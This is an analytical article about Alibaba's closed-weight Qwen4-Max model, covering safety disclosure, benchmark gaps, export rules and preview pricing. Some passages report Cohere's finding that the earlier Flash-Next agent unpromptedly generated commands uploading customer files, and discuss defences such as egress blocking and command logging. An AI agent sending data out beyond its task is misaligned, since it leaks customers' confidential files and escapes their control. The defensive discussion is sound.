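The filtering is especially hard for outsiders to check because Alibaba discloses little about its data. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from December 2025, scored the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 gives the number of tokens and languages and the general kinds of text.

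Chinese developers normally publish little about safety. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had results by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately, and the count may slightly understate how much they publish if it includes many minor variants of the same model. Even so, Alibaba's two results on launch day were more than most of these models got.

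### Outside safety tests

Radar Digital's launch-day article names no government institute or independent laboratory that had tested Qwen4-Max for dangerous abilities, and says the safeguards still need external evaluation. Institutes sometimes test models without publishing the results, so one may have tested Qwen4-Max privately. The benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and Vals AI measure how well the model works, not whether it refuses to help make a weapon.

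Tests of earlier Qwen models are a poor substitute for tests of Qwen4-Max. Cohere's 2026 experiments examined what an agent does unprompted, not misuse. An undated study by Failure First examined misuse, but in the much older Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 generations. It used language models to grade 21,939 results from 33 Qwen models, with the aim of checking whether Qwen3 was really much safer than Qwen2.5.

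In one set of tests that showed no successful attacks on Qwen3, the study found that 75 of the 77 records were error messages with the code 402, which means "payment required". The model had apparently never received those harmful requests, so it had not refused them.

After accounting for the errors, the study found no evidence of a large improvement in safety. Qwen3 gave more replies than Qwen2.5 that complied with only part of a harmful request. Whether that is an improvement depends on which part the model answers. The episode is a good reason to ask for the underlying records when any company reports a very low rate of harmful answers.

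### Could Qwen4-Max do the same?

Cohere's report is not evidence that Qwen4-Max uploads files unasked. The two models share an architecture, but a tendency to contact certain addresses comes from training. Alibaba may have fixed the problem when it trained Qwen4-Max, or the tendency could have carried over if the company reused the same training environments. Most customers would never notice uploads that occur in less than one call in 100,000.

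The original worry was that a company could run a model on its own servers and still lose data to China. But Qwen4-Max customers send every prompt to Alibaba's cloud, so they have to trust Alibaba with that text anyway.

An agent, however, can reach more than the text in the prompt. The model runs in Alibaba's data centre, but a coding tool usually executes the model's commands on the customer's computer. If Qwen4-Max generated the same upload command, the customer's computer would execute it, and a variation could send a file the customer never meant to share.

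Cornelißen recommends blocking an agent's outgoing connections except those the task needs, blocking the address that provides cloud access keys, and logging every command, including those that fail. These precautions make sense for any model, whatever the reason for Flash-Next's behavior. They need one adjustment for Qwen4-Max because its coding tool has to stay connected to Alibaba. Customers can allow the tool that connection and have the model's commands run in a separate container without it.

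Somebody could also repeat Cohere's test on Qwen4-Max. A tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 per cent chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000 calls. At 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per call, the test would cost about $2,250. Running the same tasks on two or three rival models would cost more but would provide the comparison missing from Cohere's report.

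## Closed weights and the end of the preview

Nobody outside Alibaba can download Qwen4-Max. The launch post of 16 November does not mention releasing the model's weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. In the post's last paragraph, Alibaba promises smaller open-source models from the same lineage, trained with the same generation of methods, but gives no sizes or dates. 钛媒体 reported that small and medium-sized models would come out one after another. In *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026), EconoTimes expected them soon.

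### The first smaller model

On 17 November, 박정환 found no Qwen4 weights on Qwen's page at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. By 5 December, at least one Qwen4 model was downloadable: Qwen4-35B-A3B, the small model whose lookup table can stay on a solid-state drive. Its main network is about a seventieth the size of Qwen4-Max's, and it uses 3 billion parameters for each token, compared with 71 billion for Qwen4-Max.

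Alibaba also sells access to the small model on its own servers. Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* lists it directly below Qwen4-Max, with the same million-token window and support for reasoning, tools and structured output. The two models will differ mainly in how well they perform.

Businesses have reason to check the small model's licence before building on it, because Alibaba used two different licences in August. It released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use with few conditions, but wrote its own licence for Qwen3.8-Max, with extra duties for large companies.

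### A return to the usual practice

Stan's article describes the closed weights as a difference from "earlier Qwen flagships". Within the Max line, that is true of only one model:

| Model | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, in a text-only version |
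| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

The first two entries come from *Primers • Alibaba Qwen 2.5*, a set of technical notes, and *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

Stan's description makes more sense if "flagship" means the largest model of a generation. Until Qwen3-Max came out, the largest general-purpose Qwen3 model was Qwen3-235B-A22B, which anyone could download. This probably also explains why *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* dates the closing of Alibaba's top models to late 2025, even though the Max line had been closed from the start. Either way, Qwen3.8-Max was the exception, and Alibaba went back to its earlier practice three months later.

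### The gap between open and closed models

Opening Qwen4-Max would probably have given Alibaba the best downloadable model by a wide margin. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, the best models with released weights were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, with 32 points each. Qwen4-Max scored 43 three weeks later. (The 34 points for Qwen3.8-Max belong to Alibaba's hosted version.)

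Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between open and closed models had widened from 3 points to 12 with the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. But Artificial Analysis counted Kimi as an open model even though Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best model with released weights trailed Opus by 26 points and also scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, which had 36.

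The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. Multiplying the difference on each test by the test's weight shows where most of the 12 points come from:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 28 at most | 2.7 at least |
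| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |

Artificial Analysis gives no FrontierCode score for Kimi in its announcement, but the best open model on that test scored 28, so Kimi cannot have done better. These four tests make up half of the index and account for at least 11 of the 12 points. The two models scored almost the same on the other half.

Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode were new to the index and together contribute more than 6 points. Kimi was the same model before and after the update, so the jump from 3 to 12 comes from the harder tests, not from open models falling further behind in a month.

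The gap has since grown for a different reason. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 65, which is 19 points above Kimi and 33 above the best downloadable models of October. Had it been downloadable, Qwen4-Max would have cut the 33-point gap to 22. At low reasoning effort, though, Opus 5.5 scored well below Kimi.

### Why Alibaba may have kept the weights

Alibaba gave no reason in its launch post. Money, competition, safety and Chinese policy are all possible reasons, but some fit the company's behaviour better than others.

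The best explanation for the closed weights is financial. When a model is open, other cloud companies can sell access to it and undercut the developer. In August, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* predicted that this competition would be a main benefit of the open weights, since few teams could run a model of 2.4 trillion parameters themselves. Lower prices for customers would mean less income for Alibaba, which had already tried to limit the loss by requiring larger hosts to get a separate licence. With closed weights, it has no competing hosts. The small open models can still attract developers to Qwen without taking much business away from the flagship.

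Competition with other developers could have pushed Alibaba either to release the weights or to withhold them. The Qwen Team had already published the basic design, including formulas, in August, so withholding the weights did not keep that design secret. But a rival with the weights could train the model further or use it to teach a smaller one. Open models also bring prestige. DeepLearning.AI notes that Moonshot and the Chinese developer Z.ai took turns leading the open models while Alibaba kept its best ones closed. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days of Moonshot making Kimi K3 available. In late October, Moonshot was still holding back the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Alibaba may have felt less pressure to release its own.

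Safety is a weaker explanation. Closed weights make it harder to remove a model's safeguards, and Alibaba somewhat emphasized safety at the launch. But the measures Stan lists, filtered training data and extra safety training, do not require closed weights, and Alibaba had opened a model of the same main size only three months earlier. Alibaba may have judged the new model too capable to release openly, but then it would have had good reason to say so. The attempted upload that Cohere reported in October does not explain the decision either, because keeping the weights closed would not correct that fault.

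Chinese policy is harder to assess. On 16 October, a month before the launch, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the main terms:

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Deploying a restricted model overseas | Covered |
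| Foreign access through a website, an app or an API | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| New open-source exports | Simplified licensing |

The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

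The draft may have made an open release harder, but there is no evidence that it was the deciding reason Alibaba kept the weights closed. Its terms do not clearly favour closed models. If Alibaba runs Qwen4-Max on servers in Singapore, where it has a separate price list, that could count as deploying a model overseas, while an open release would at least qualify for the simpler licence. Alibaba also released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B after the draft came out, although the rules may treat a small model differently from a flagship.

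### What closed weights mean for confidential data

A law firm that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send its clients' files to anyone. Few firms could run a model the size of Qwen4-Max, but open weights would also help those that couldn't. Any provider can host an open model, so customers can choose a provider that keeps none of their data, as DeepLearning.AI points out. Because Qwen4-Max's weights are closed, its customers have to accept Alibaba's terms.

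Those terms depend on the product. Alibaba uses personal Token Plan subscribers' conversations to improve its models but promises not to train on teams' conversations. It could still store text it doesn't train on, so customers with secrets to protect also need to know how long Alibaba keeps their conversations and who can read them.

Alibaba Cloud says both editions of Token Plan are available only in its Beijing region. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to China therefore cannot use the subscription to process them, whatever Alibaba promises about training. It could pay by the token in another region if its rules allow that. Otherwise, it could use Qwen3.8-Max from a host it trusts or run the weaker Qwen4-35B-A3B itself.

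### What researchers can still study

Researchers can pay to send prompts to Qwen4-Max, but they cannot see the calculations that produce its answers. They cannot check, for example, which blocks of a million-token input its sparse attention selects, or whether its four residual branches divide the work as they do in the small test models. *LOCKS*, the study that cut Flash-Next's attention budget to as few as 64 tokens, required a model that researchers could modify.

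The same experiments are possible on Qwen4-35B-A3B, which belongs to the same generation. They should show how the mechanisms work, but they are a less reliable guide to how well the mechanisms work in Qwen4-Max, because a model 70 times larger may have learned to use them differently.

Some tests of behaviour need only the API. In its follow-up experiments, Cohere had Flash-Next continue a text that already contained part of a command. Qwen3.8-Max's API supports this through a feature called prefix completion. If Qwen4-Max's API does too, outsiders could try the same experiment, though they would have to trust that Alibaba had not added a filter between the model and the reply.

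A downloaded model also stays the same, so another group can repeat an experiment years later. With a hosted model, Alibaba decides how long that is possible.

### What closed weights do against misuse

Alibaba can close the accounts of people who misuse Qwen4-Max and can add a new safeguard for all users at once. It could do neither if people ran copies on their own computers, where they could also train away the model's refusals in private.

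Closing Qwen4-Max's weights offers limited protection because Alibaba cannot recall Qwen3.8-Max. Anyone who can afford the hardware can keep running the older model without supervision, so the closure withholds only the new model's added capabilities. Qwen4-Max scores nine points higher on the Artificial Analysis index, but the index does not measure help with weapons or cyberattacks. Finding out whether an open Qwen4-Max would add a little risk or a lot would require testing both models on dangerous tasks.

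### The last days of the preview

The full model became generally available on 16 November, five days into the preview, TechNode reports. Subscribers could then choose between the two versions until the preview ended at midnight on 25 November, Beijing time. The full model cost the standard number of credits, and the preview cost a fifth of that.

Alibaba Cloud confirms in its documentation that it has retired the preview. The old name, qwen4-max-preview, still works, but requests now go to Qwen4-Max and use credits at the standard rate. The company warns that calls may cost more and asks customers to change the name in their settings.

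Under Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy*, customers normally get at least 14 days' notice before a preview closes, and calls to it then fail. The Qwen4-Max preview lasted 14 days and 14 hours, so Alibaba had to give notice on the first day to comply. Alibaba instead redirected the old name to a different version, which kept customers' software running but automatically moved anyone who missed the notice to a higher price.

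If the standard rate did not change, the same job now takes five times as many credits as it did on the preview, or 12.5 times as many for teams that had worked at night. The cheapest personal plan, with 20,000 credits a month, would have covered 100 jobs of 200 credits each on the preview and would now cover 20. Subscribers who run out of credits can buy another 20,000 for 100 yuan, more than twice the price of the plan. Kowalski recommends comparing the credits used per task before and after the switch.

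Alibaba now gives personal subscribers a 60 per cent night discount on Qwen3.8-Max, but not on Qwen4-Max. If credits follow the pay-as-you-go prices, ordinary input and output cost about half as much on the older model at night as on the new one. Cached input still costs more on Qwen3.8-Max, which also tends to use more tokens, so a long agent job could be cheaper on Qwen4-Max even at night.

### How the preview and the release differed

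The documented differences are in access and price:

| | Qwen4-Max-Preview | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Developer access | Token Plan only | Token Plan or pay-as-you-go |
| Use in automated scripts and products | Forbidden | Allowed with pay-as-you-go |
| Token Plan rate | 20% of standard, or 8% for teams at night | Standard |
| Listed abilities | Reasoning, visual understanding, text generation | The same |
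| Context window | 1,000,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
| Maximum output | 393,216 tokens | 393,216 tokens |

The release also gives customers more protection against a sudden shutdown. Alibaba Cloud's policy is to give customers three months' notice before it retires a stable model, which should be enough time to test a replacement.

It is less clear whether the model itself changed. Alibaba Cloud's entry for 16 November describes Qwen4-Max without comparing it with the preview. Five days is a short time for further training, and Alibaba had promised not to change the preview while it ran, so the two may have been nearly identical. But Alibaba could have been finishing a better version before the preview opened. The user who found fewer gaps between the parts of a 3D scene with the release may have noticed a real improvement or just got a better result on the second try.

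A test that used the old name after 25 November measured the release, even if its author labelled the result "preview". Because the preview's weights are closed and its name now redirects to the release, outsiders can no longer run the two versions side by side.
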